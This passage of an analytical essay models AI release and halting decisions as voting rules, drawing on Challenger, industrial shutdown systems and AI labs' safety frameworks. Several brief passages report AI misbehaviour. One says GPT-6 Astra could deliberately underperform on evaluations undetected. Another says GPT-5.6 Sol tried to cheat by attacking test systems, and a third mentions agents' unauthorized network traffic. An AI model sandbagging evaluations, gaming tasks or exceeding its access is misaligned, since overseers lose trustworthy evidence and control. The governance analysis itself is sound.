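The launch decision shows that counting required approvals is not enough. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against it because of the cold. According to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*, the NASA official George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's executives asked for a break to talk in private, then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know about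 the engineers' original advice.

In principle, Thiokol's refusal should have been enough to stop the launch. But officials higher up received only a final yes, which looked the same as an undisputed approval. Sah and Stiglitz's assumption that each level passes on only a verdict describes this failure well. Another level of approval would have helped only if the people there had heard about the objection or examined the seals themselves.

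The standard of proof had also changed. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" to launch. In a normal review, he said, the people proposing a launch had to show that it was safe.

How evaluators treat inconclusive evidence can matter a lot. In an example from Sah and Stiglitz, where evidence is only sometimes conclusive, two evaluators must both approve a project. They accept no bad projects if each needs proof that a project is good, but they accept 16% of bad projects if each approves whenever they lack proof that a project is bad.

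The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) emphasizes conditions that existed before the launch decision and early warnings that people at NASA ignored or misinterpreted. Passages from her 1996 book, collected in *From Diana Vaughan's book*, describe how engineers and managers used many tests to justify treating the joint as an acceptable risk. They also came to believe in its redundancy, since it had a second seal in case the first failed. But cold weather could stiffen both seals at once, so the second gave less protection against cold than against a fault in the first seal alone.

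People often summarize Vaughan's explanation as the "normalization of deviance", meaning that repeated departures from what a design should do come to seem normal. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Slater and Pomeroy (2024) argue that earlier analyses often relied too much on single causes like this one. They instead map how decisions passed between NASA and its contractors.

The explanations suggest different remedies. If NASA had too few effective checks, it needed another one. If years of successful flights had led everyone to accept the same damage, another official with the same background would probably have approved the launch too. The engineers objected on the evening before the launch, so not everyone shared the error by then, but their managers could still point to a long history of accepting the risk.

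Researchers cannot tell from one accident how much each cause contributed, especially since they chose this launch because they knew it had failed. They would also need to study flights that went ahead after similar arguments and returned safely.

After the accident, NASA began experimenting with numerical risk analysis, which estimates the probabilities of different failures. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that one goal was to assess risks independently of the normal engineering analyses. The programme's manager, Benjamin Buchbinder, said the method could also detect failures with a common cause. This addresses shared errors better than having another person approve the same analysis.

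### Mistakes that leave no record

The Challenger accident showed everyone that the launch had been a mistake. When NASA postpones a launch, the delay is immediately public, but nobody learns whether the shuttle would have flown safely. Officials therefore have to justify the delay by citing an accident that might never have happened. *Acceptable Risks* describes the resulting pressure on such agencies, whose political superiors tell them not to hold back important technologies, but whose public tolerates almost no accidents.

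The same problem distorts what a company learns from its own decisions. Suppose one evaluator with the usual error rates reviews 950 safe models and 50 dangerous ones, and the company later identifies every dangerous model it released. It learns of the 10 wrongful releases, but not that 190 of its 230 refusals were wrong. Requiring two signatures would then cut wrongful releases from 10 to 2 but raise wrongful refusals from 190 to 342.

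If a dangerous release does ten times as much harm as a safe one does good, requiring a second signature avoids 80 units of loss but gives up 152 units of gain, so the company is worse off. If the harm is 100 times as great, the same change leaves the company much better off. Its records show an 80% fall in known mistakes in both cases, so counting those mistakes cannot distinguish them.

When accidents are rare, the bias can favour laxity instead. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If each launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all succeed 38% of the time. During such a run, managers see the drawbacks of every delay and no benefit from caution. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) describes organizational "cycles of failure". NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The Daily Texan's *Researchers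 study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016) reports a finding by Francisco Polidoro and his team that mistakes occur when organizations focus too much on innovation at the expense of safety.

Some errors of omission do become known. In a study of disagreement among people who judge start-ups, Gius recalls that the investor Fred Wilson publicly discussed his decision not to invest in Airbnb. Wilson could recognize the mistake because others funded the company and it succeeded. If his refusal had been enough to stop Airbnb, nobody would have known what he missed. Members of a polyarchy can therefore discover some of their wrongful refusals, which usually stay hidden in a hierarchy.

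Investors can also follow the companies they reject. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses one firm's records on more than 8,000 possible investments. Companies that the firm examined more closely did better, which suggests some skill, but only 13% of the companies it backed later raised more than $25 million. Lyonnet and Stern (2025) find that venture capitalists make both kinds of error, backing some companies that predictably do poorly and passing on others that predictably do well. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because an investor's money and advice may change how a company performs.

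An AI company could keep similar records of the models it refuses, including each evaluator's reasons and what later testing found. If it releases a model after a delay, or a competitor releases a similar one, it may learn something about whether the refusal was necessary. But a few safe months would be weak evidence about a danger that appears once in thousands of uses.

### From frequent decisions to rare ones

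The average fund in Csaszar's study bought about 16 stocks a quarter and could see the results within months. Buying a bad stock cost it roughly as much as failing to buy an equally good one, and it could sell the bad stock later. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two crews. AI companies have no comparable record for catastrophic models.

Error rates from funds or shuttle launches therefore cannot replace the missing error rates in the release calculation. It is more reasonable to apply what these cases show about the decision process. The fund study supports the prediction that organizations accept fewer proposals when more people must agree. The Challenger record shows that an organization can weaken a required approval without removing it, by demanding a different standard of proof or concealing an objection. Neither finding establishes how many evaluators a company needs.

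The company could estimate some of its evaluators' error rates without releasing anything dangerous. For example, it could occasionally give them a realistic evaluation file containing a known but well-hidden danger and record whether they approve the release. If they wrongly approved 20 of 100 such cases, their true rate of wrongful approval on similar cases would probably be between 13% and 29%. The company should treat this estimate as optimistic, because evaluators might work more carefully if they recognized the test, and planted dangers might be easier to find than real ones.

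## Why the rule for halting mirrors the rule for release

If a release needs four approvals out of five, two refusals are enough to block it. So any rule that sets how many people must agree before something goes ahead also sets how many can stop it. A company can easily overlook this when it decides who may halt a running model, and so write a halting rule that contradicts its release rule.

### Approvals and vetoes

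Sah and Stiglitz make this point in their 1985 draft. In most of their work, a project goes ahead only if somebody approves it, but they also consider organizations where every project goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. In what they call a veto polyarchy, either of two units can stop a project alone, while in a veto hierarchy both have to veto it.

Suppose each unit approves a given project with probability p and otherwise vetoes it. In a veto polyarchy, the first unit vetoes it with probability 1 − p. If the first unit lets it through, the second vetoes it with the same probability, so the total chance of a veto is

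$$(1-p)+p(1-p)=1-p^2$$

In a veto polyarchy, either unit can block the project, so if each approves it with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p², as in an ordinary hierarchy. The number of evaluations is also the same. In a veto hierarchy, the project is blocked only if both units veto it, which happens with probability (1 − p)², so it goes ahead with probability p(2 − p), as in an ordinary polyarchy. For larger groups, requiring k approvals out of n is the same as letting any n − k + 1 members block the project.

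Letting a running model continue is equivalent to approving a project. If a halt needs everyone's agreement, a single member who sees no danger can keep the model running, as in a polyarchy. If all members must renew the model's permission to run, any one of them can halt it by refusing, as in a hierarchy. A company that requires unanimity for both releases and halts is therefore as strict as possible about danger before release and as lax as possible afterwards.

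The equivalence leaves out the effort of coordination. Firms in an ordinary polyarchy don't need to tell one another anything, but in a veto polyarchy each unit must tell the others which projects it has rejected. In a veto hierarchy, the lower bureau must tell the higher one. A veto on a running model likewise has to reach someone who can switch the model off.

The two versions also differ when an evaluator fails to respond. Suppose each of five evaluators is unavailable 10% of the time and otherwise has the usual error rates. If a model runs unless someone objects, an absent evaluator counts as consenting, and 37% of safe models and 0.17% of dangerous ones keep running. If all five must renew the model's permission, an absent evaluator counts as refusing, and the figures fall to 19% and 0.02%. Renewal is safer if messages get lost, but it stops more safe models by accident.

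Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a form of renewal for AI agents, which keep acting on an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have a named owner and an expiry date, and would stop on that date unless someone renewed it. How strict this rule is depends on who may renew an agent. At the usual error rates, about 67% of dangerous agents would keep running if any one of five people could renew them alone.

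### Five evaluators as alarms

An evaluator's acceptance rates for release also determine their alarm rates for a halt, where an alarm is a vote to halt. An evaluator who approves 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones raises an alarm on 20% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. The next table uses the main example, in which 95% of models are safe and a dangerous one does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A halted model brings neither gain nor loss.

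| Alarms needed to halt | Approvals needed to keep running | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | Value per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 99.97% | 67.2% | 0.31 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 99.3% | 26.3% | 0.67 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.61 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.67% | −0.37 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | −2.41 |

The best rule is to halt on two alarms. It has the same value as releasing on four approvals because the two rules are equivalent, since four approvals out of five leave at most one objection. If a halt needs all five alarms, two thirds of dangerous models keep running, and the company would do better to switch off every model.

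Suppose four evaluators think a model is dangerous and one thinks it is safe. At the usual error rates, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 5% to 77%. A company that requires unanimity both to release a model and to halt one would refuse to release this model, but would leave it running if users already had it.

### What changes once a model is running

The two decisions mirror each other exactly only if the evidence and the stakes are the same. After release, both may have changed. The loss ratio for a halt is

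$$\beta_{\text{halt}}=\frac{\text{chance the model is dangerous}}{\text{chance it is safe}}\times\frac{\text{harm a halt would still prevent}}{\text{cost of halting a safe model}}$$

With the usual five evaluators, the best rule requires one alarm to halt if this ratio is above 64, two if it is between 4 and 64, three if it is between 1/4 and 4, and four if it is between 1/64 and 1/4.

Halting a safe model can cause a greater loss than never releasing it, because people have come to rely on it. A hospital that has built its records system around a model can't return to its old system overnight. In the main example, the loss ratio is 5.3. If disruption doubles the loss from a needless halt, the ratio falls to 2.6 and the company should wait for three alarms. An increase of about a third is enough to make three alarms the right number. Waiting for a fourth alarm would be justified only if the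 loss from a needless halt were more than 21 times the gain from the model.

A halt cannot undo harm already done, so if 60% of the possible harm has already happened, the ratio falls to 2.1 and three alarms are again best. Similarly, if someone has stolen a copy of the model, switching off the original may prevent very little harm. But past harm is also strong evidence that the model is dangerous, which raises the ratio.

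Passing the release review is also evidence that a model is safe. If release required four of five approvals and the evaluators' errors were independent, only about one in 2,100 released models is dangerous. The loss ratio for a later review with fresh, independent evidence is then about 0.05, and the company should halt the model only if four evaluators raise an alarm. But in the earlier example, where all five evaluators relied on a report that missed 10% of dangers, about one in 190 released models is dangerous, so three alarms should be enough.

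An incident can reverse this. If an event is 100 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one, it raises the loss ratio a hundredfold, and two alarms are enough in both cases. So a company could reasonably require more alarms in a routine review than after an incident. It should not treat the original approvals as separate evidence if the incident shows they all rested on the same mistake.

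A pause loses less of a safe model's value than a permanent halt does. If it loses only a twentieth, the ratio rises from 5.3 to 105, as it does for a delayed release, so a single alarm would justify a pause. This assumes that the model would otherwise keep running without any investigation. If the company can investigate while the model is running, the pause prevents only the harm that would have happened during the investigation. When gains and harms both build up steadily, the gains lost and the harm prevented shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio is still 5.3. Pausing on a single alarm would then be worthwhile only if a dangerous model could do more than about 60% of its harm during the investigation.

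### How long a halt takes

In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz rank the three structures by delay, assuming that each accepted project loses value in proportion to the number of evaluations done one after another. A committee has the shortest delay, followed by a polyarchy and then a hierarchy. Each unit added to a polyarchy increases the delay by less than the one before, because a project rarely has to reach the last unit.

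Delay in halting a dangerous model leaves it running. Suppose each review takes a day. A halt that needs five signatures in sequence takes five days, even if everyone agrees. If the request passes from one person to the next until somebody orders a halt, it takes 1.25 days on average at the usual error rates. A committee takes one day. Before release, a slow procedure keeps a dangerous model away from users while the reviewers work, so the main harm is that safe models are released later.

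Committee members also need time to talk. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if each member needs a fixed time to explain what they know, the total time is proportional to the number of members, n, when each addresses everyone at once, and to n(n − 1) when they talk in pairs. If each explanation takes 15 minutes, five members need 75 minutes in one meeting but five hours in separate conversations.

Real response times vary, which makes unanimity slower still. Suppose five members will all eventually vote to halt a dangerous model, and each takes a day on average, with exponentially distributed times. If they work in parallel, the first alarm arrives after about 5 hours on average, the second after 11 and the fifth after 55. Requiring a second alarm therefore adds about 6 hours to the wait for the first, while requiring all five adds more than two days.

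Stock exchanges avoid this delay with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody then has to decide during the panic. An AI company could define similar triggers, such as an agent gaining access to systems outside its test environment. Such triggers work only for dangers that someone has anticipated and can recognize. Engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorized traffic from agents in May 2026, but an audit established its wider significance only in July.

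### How false alarms add up

A company decides on a release once, but it may have to judge a running model every week. Each review gives every evaluator another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose five members each have a 2% chance of doing so in any week. If any one of them can halt the model, the chance of a needless halt in a given week is

$$1-0.98^5=9.6\%$$

The next table shows how the risk grows if the members' false alarms are independent and someone clears each one within the week.

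| Alarms needed in the same week | Needless halt in one week | At least one in ten weeks | At least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 64% | 99.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 3.8% | 18% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.4% |

If one alarm were enough to halt a model, the company would halt a safe one about five times a year. To reduce this to once a year, each member would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.4% a week. They might do this by becoming more accurate or by ignoring weaker signs of danger.

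Repeated reviews also give members more chances to notice a real danger. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of noticing it in any week, and an alarm, once raised, stays open until someone investigates. On average, the first alarm comes after 1.5 weeks, the second after 2.5 and the fifth after 10.7. If the company counted only alarms raised in the same week, it would wait an average of 3.8 weeks for two.

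Keeping alarms open therefore helps to catch dangerous models, but it can also let false alarms pile up. If nobody clears them, the chance that two of the five members will have false alarms open at the same time within ten weeks is 23%, compared with 3.8% if someone clears them weekly. A two-alarm rule works much better if the company investigates the first alarm promptly.

### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

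Engineers face the same choice when they design systems that automatically shut down a chemical plant or close a pipeline. Such a system can fail to act when needed, which is like a missed halt, or act for no reason, which is like a needless halt and is called a spurious trip. Engineers often install several sensors or valves and use a voting rule to combine them. In a 2-out-of-3 system, for example, the plant shuts down if at least two of the three devices signal a shutdown.

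Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, explains the mirror rule using two safety valves on one pipeline. Closing either valve stops the flow, so only one has to work in an emergency. But either valve could close accidentally, so both must stay open to avoid a needless stop. Ye's general rule matches the committee's. If any two of five sensors can shut down a plant, at least four must be free of false readings to prevent a needless shutdown. Ye also notes that an industry technical report contains an error in this conversion for 2-out-of-4 systems.

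Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, count how many faults each arrangement can tolerate. A k-of-n system can still shut down if n − k devices fail to respond, and it can keep running despite k − 1 false signals. These numbers add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of devices, a system that tolerates one more false signal tolerates one fewer failure to respond.

The chances of failure depend on four quantities. Let d be the yearly rate at which a device develops a hidden fault that would stop it working in an emergency, and T the time between tests that would reveal the fault. Let s be the yearly rate of false signals from one device, and R the time needed to repair it. When dT and sR are small and the devices fail independently, Ye's formulas give:

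| Shuts down on | Chance of failing when needed | False shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | dT/2 | s |
| 1 of 2 | (dT)²/3 | 2s |
| 2 of 2 | dT | 2s²R |
| 2 of 3 | (dT)² | 6s²R |

A single device's hidden fault lasts half the test interval on average, which gives a failure probability of dT/2. A 1-out-of-2 system fails only if both devices have hidden faults at once. A 2-out-of-3 system fails if any two devices do, and because there are three possible pairs, it is three times as likely to fail as the 1-out-of-2 system. A 2-out-of-2 system shuts down falsely only if one device gives a false signal, at a combined rate of 2s, and the other does the same before anyone repairs the first, with probability sR. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, use the same reasoning for dangerous faults, where the second device fails while the first is still out of action.

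Some faults affect every device at once, and c is their share of all faults. In each formula with a squared rate, (1 − c)d replaces d, or (1 − c)s replaces s, to count only the independent faults. To account for the shared faults, Ye adds cdT/2 to the chance of failing when needed or cs to the rate of false shutdowns. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the international standard's version, which has similar terms for shared faults but separate treatment for faults that the system detects itself.

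Suppose d is 0.02 a year, s is 0.1 a year, tests are a year apart and repairs take a week. The next table compares independent faults with a case where 5% are shared.

| Shuts down on | Fails when needed, independent | Fails when needed, 5% shared | False shutdowns per century, independent | False shutdowns per century, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.013% | 0.062% | 20 | 20 |
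| 2 of 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.040% | 0.086% | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The 2-out-of-3 system is much better than a single device both at working when needed and at avoiding false shutdowns. According to the trade magazine PTQ (2024), it does no better than 1-out-of-2 at the first or 2-out-of-2 at the second. But with 5% shared faults, it comes close to both. That makes it a good compromise when both errors are serious, although simplified formulas like these are suitable only for comparing designs, according to PTQ.

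Published comparisons can make an extra device look better than it is. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) finds that moving from one device to two, either of which can trigger a shutdown (1-out-of-2), cuts the chance of failing when needed from 3.3% to 0.14% and doubles the rate of false shutdowns. The 0.14% is about what the formula gives if the devices fail independently. If 5% of faults affected both devices, the chance of failure would be 0.3%.

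A 2-out-of-3 system also shows what can happen when a committee member is missing. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, if one device gets stuck signaling a shutdown, the other two become a 1-out-of-2 system. If it gets stuck not signaling one, they become a 2-out-of-2 system. If any two of three evaluators can halt a model, the committee catches 90% of dangerous models at the usual error rates. When one evaluator is away, the other two catch 96% if the absence counts as a vote to halt, but only 64% if it counts as a vote against halting. The company should decide in advance how to count an absence, or appoint a deputy.

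False shutdowns can make a plant less safe. Lundteigen and Rausand write that shutdowns and restarts stress equipment, and that an unwanted activation can itself be dangerous, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. A one-alarm rule for AI models could fail in a similar way if managers responded to repeated needless halts by taking away the evaluators' power to halt.

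Lundteigen and Rausand also caution that the two failures can have different shared causes. A stuck valve may fail to close in an emergency, but sticking won't make it close too early. Similarly, a report that overlooks a danger could cause several AI evaluators to miss it, while a misleading news story could cause several to raise a false alarm. A company would have to measure the correlation between evaluators' misses separately from the correlation between their false alarms.

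The formulas transfer to AI companies less well than the mirror rule does. Engineers can test a valve many times, and a valve doesn't behave differently, as a person might, because others are also voting. Still, a company can shorten its own test interval, T, by holding halt drills. If faults are independent, testing twice as often halves a single device's chance of failing when needed and quarters that of a 1-out-of-2 system. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly ask companies to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a model.

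### Launch polls and the andon cord

Before a rocket launch, the controllers at each station take turns saying "go" or "no-go". As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, one "no-go" holds the rocket, so the launch follows a hierarchy's rule. The controllers don't have to persuade one another. Each also has to answer, so nobody can mistake an absent or undecided controller for one who agrees.

The poll suits a decision where waiting does little harm and going ahead is irreversible. If ten controllers each had a 2% chance of a needless "no-go", they would hold 18% of countdowns unnecessarily, which would be frustrating but far better than losing a crew. Controllers also usually watch different systems, so each needs a veto for the same reason that specialists do when they check a model for different dangers.

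The andon cord applies the same principle to work already under way. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull the cord and stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Offshore oil installations have a similar rule called stop-work authority. In a factory of 1,000 workers, if each pulled the cord needlessly once in 1,000 working days, the line would still stop about once a day. Such a rule is practical only if the factory can check the problem and restart quickly.

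Protection from punishment matters because a person who can halt a model alone may hesitate to do so. Strategic voting already gives evaluators a reason to hold back, because one alarm halts the model just as one refusal blocks a release that requires unanimous approval. Fear of punishment would make them even less likely to raise an alarm, including when the evidence justifies a halt.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the launch poll and the cord as illustrations and say that neither is evidence that such rules would work for AI. They also warn against judging a company by how often it stops, since frequent stops may mean alert supervisors or weak earlier checks. The number of challenges that changed a decision would be more informative, especially if the company recorded the reasons.

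### Restarting a halted model

Restarting a halted model is a separate decision and needs its own threshold. If any one member can halt or restart a model, whoever acts last decides whether it runs.

Halted models are more likely to be dangerous than models that kept running. The next table starts from the main example and assumes that five new evaluators, with the usual error rates and independent evidence, decide whether to restart a halted model.

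| Alarms that the halt required | Halted models that are dangerous | Loss ratio for restart | Approvals needed to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 7.3% | 7.8 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 17% | 20 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 46% | 86 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 85% | 577 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 98% | 5,389 | No restart on these votes |

A company that halts models easily should therefore be willing to restart many of them after a proper review. If it halts them only when nearly everyone is alarmed, it should be much more reluctant to restart them. These thresholds apply to an unchanged model. If the company has repaired the fault, it needs evidence about the repaired version, much as it would for a new release.

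The company should also limit how often someone can ask for a restart without new evidence. When a restart needs four approvals, a single vote restarts only 0.67% of dangerous models. If the company instead holds up to ten votes with different evaluators and, like a polyarchy, restarts a model as soon as one vote passes, it restarts 6.5% of them.

Restarting is also risky. Ye notes that people can make mistakes when they reset and restart a plant, and Lundteigen and Rausand list start-up as a time of increased risk. A company that restarts an AI model may likewise have to restore user access and permissions while checking that its monitoring still works. The company can reduce the risk by restoring access in stages and setting a lower threshold for halting the model again.

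Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. The stop ends automatically unless that body extends it, so the body's decision rule is again a halting rule. If the body has five members with the usual error rates, 67% of dangerous models will start running again when an extension requires a unanimous vote, compared with fewer than 1% when it requires two votes. The company must also decide what happens if the body misses the deadline, because under an automatic restart even a model that all five members consider dangerous would go back into use.

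## Who approves the release of an AI model

The rules for releasing and halting a model both depend on who can say yes or no. The largest AI developers publish documents about how they decide on releases, but without enough detail to model the decisions as votes. OpenAI's documents are the most explicit about who decides, and they allow one person to approve a release.

### One decision-maker at OpenAI

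OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

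| Step | Who acts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Report test results and safeguards | OpenAI staff | Evidence, no vote |
| Recommend what to do | Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Advice |
| Decide on the release | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Approval |
| Review the decision | Board of directors, through its Safety and Security Committee | May reverse it |

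Only the chief executive's approval is necessary to release a model. The company's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group can't block a release even by delaying its advice. The leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final word on what the group recommends. A recommendation to release may therefore not reflect disagreement within the group.

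How much the advice matters depends on how the chief executive weighs the stakes. Suppose the group and the chief executive judge a model independently, each with the usual error rates of 20%. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the odds that the model is safe stay at 19 to 1, as in the main example. A chief executive who thinks a dangerous release does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good should therefore release the model only if both judgments are favourable. The judgments then work in series, and 4% of dangerous models get out. A chief executive who puts the harm at only 10 times the gain should release the model if either judgment is favourable. The judgments then work in parallel, and 36% get out.

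The board's power is also hard to place in series or parallel, because the board can reverse both refusals and approvals. If it reviewed every decision and substituted its own verdict, it would be the only evaluator. If it reviewed only approvals, it would be a second evaluator in series, but it might rarely act. Suppose the chief executive decides alone and the board examines one approval in ten before release. The share of dangerous models released falls only from 20% to 18.4%, compared with 4% if the board examines every approval. OpenAI (2025) says that the board's committee oversees major releases, but the framework does not require the board's approval for release.

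This procedure still seems to apply. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published at the same time to explain how it meets new laws, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company governs deployment.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's equivalent document is the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes a policy with capability thresholds, risk reports, executive approvals and, in some cases, external review. Anthropic sets the thresholds, writes the reports and decides on deployment. Its executives therefore approve releases, and outside reviewers only advise unless the company makes a release depend on their agreement. Under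 version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, these decisions went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The two formed a hierarchy if both had to agree.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety case, a written argument that the risks of a model are acceptable. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. That body has a veto, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. The governance body is stricter if more of its members must agree to a release.

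### Several readers of the same reports

Two documents contain most of the evidence for a release at OpenAI. A Capabilities Report gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and makes a recommendation, which informs the chief executive's decision. The board can also demand reports, but it gets them from the leadership whose decision it is reviewing.

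Suppose OpenAI required all three to approve. If their errors were independent, they would release 0.8% of dangerous models. If the danger was missing from the reports on 10% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example with five readers, they would release 5.3%. Giving the board a formal vote would therefore help much less than the formula for independent errors implies, unless the board also had its own source of evidence.

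Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert attempts to misuse the model or tests by another organization. It can also get independent opinions on the evidence. But these steps are optional, and the Frontier Governance Framework likewise says only that OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help.

A model that deliberately did badly on evaluations would make the Capabilities Report wrong for everyone who read it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. Researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, so the result isn't evidence that Astra underperformed deliberately in ordinary tests.

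### The Deployment Safety Board

An approval requirement has no effect if the people releasing a model don't ask for approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before deployment. In 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

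On paper, the board and the companies' own managers were evaluators in series, so a release needed approval from both. By this account, the managers' approval alone was enough in India. The case shows that the board could be bypassed, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happened.

Managers can limit what a strict board achieves by skipping it even occasionally. Suppose managers approve 20% of dangerous models and skip the board on a random tenth of those they approve. Then 2% of dangerous models are released even if the board rejects every dangerous model it reviews. The figure is higher if managers skip the board mainly when they expect it to refuse.

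A company could prevent this by building the approval into the software that puts a model online. OpenAI's framework already calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, as a security measure for High-capability models. It does not call for more than one approval of the release itself.

Whether a model needs approval also depends on what counts as a release. People who think of a limited trial as research may not realize that it needs approval. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes to existing models and some systems that only its employees use. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. If it wrongly decides that the framework doesn't cover a model, the model can skip the rest of the review.

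### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

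OpenAI treated doubt about Astra's abilities as a reason for caution, whereas before the Challenger launch the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe. At the next step, OpenAI's framework also puts the burden of proof on those who favor release, because the Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that led OpenAI to conclude, by 1 September, that Astra was at the Critical level. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from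 an ordinary user's account.

Most of the evidence for the safeguards also came from OpenAI. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

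A refusal rate of 91.5% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded 8.5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. Repeated attempts work like a polyarchy because one success is enough. OpenAI also uses automated classifiers and checks accounts for misuse. These layers work in series, since an attacker has to get past all of them. They protect well if they fail on different requests, but the refusal rate alone doesn't measure whether they do.

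OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It did not say who made the decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board reviewed it. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated.

It is also hard to tell how strict the standard was. The 2025 framework contained no safeguards standard for Critical cyber capabilities and required the company to halt further development until it had specified one. *Path to Astra* describes the dangers the safeguards must cover but gives no maximum acceptable probability of failure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because a company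 that decides what counts as sufficient while preparing a particular model for release may choose a standard that the model can meet.

### Several smaller decisions

OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. Axios also reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) describes these testers as people and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI would not name the organizations.

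The company had at least three proposals to consider: giving a few organizations access to the model's ordinary functions, giving the public access to those functions, and giving selected defenders access to its dangerous functions. Each has its own gains and losses, so each can need a different number of approvals. Releasing the model in stages also lets the company learn from one group of users before it gives access to the next.

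The benefit of learning depends on how good the first review was. Suppose a first stage exposes the world to 2% of a dangerous model's possible harm, and the delay reduces a safe model's gain by 5%. Half the time, the first stage reveals a dangerous model's danger and the company withdraws it. The table uses the main example with four of five approvals required. Values are per submitted model, in units of the gain from one safe release.

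| First review | Expected loss avoided by staging | Gain lost through delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators err independently | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| All rely on a report that misses 10% of dangers | 0.184 | 0.035 |

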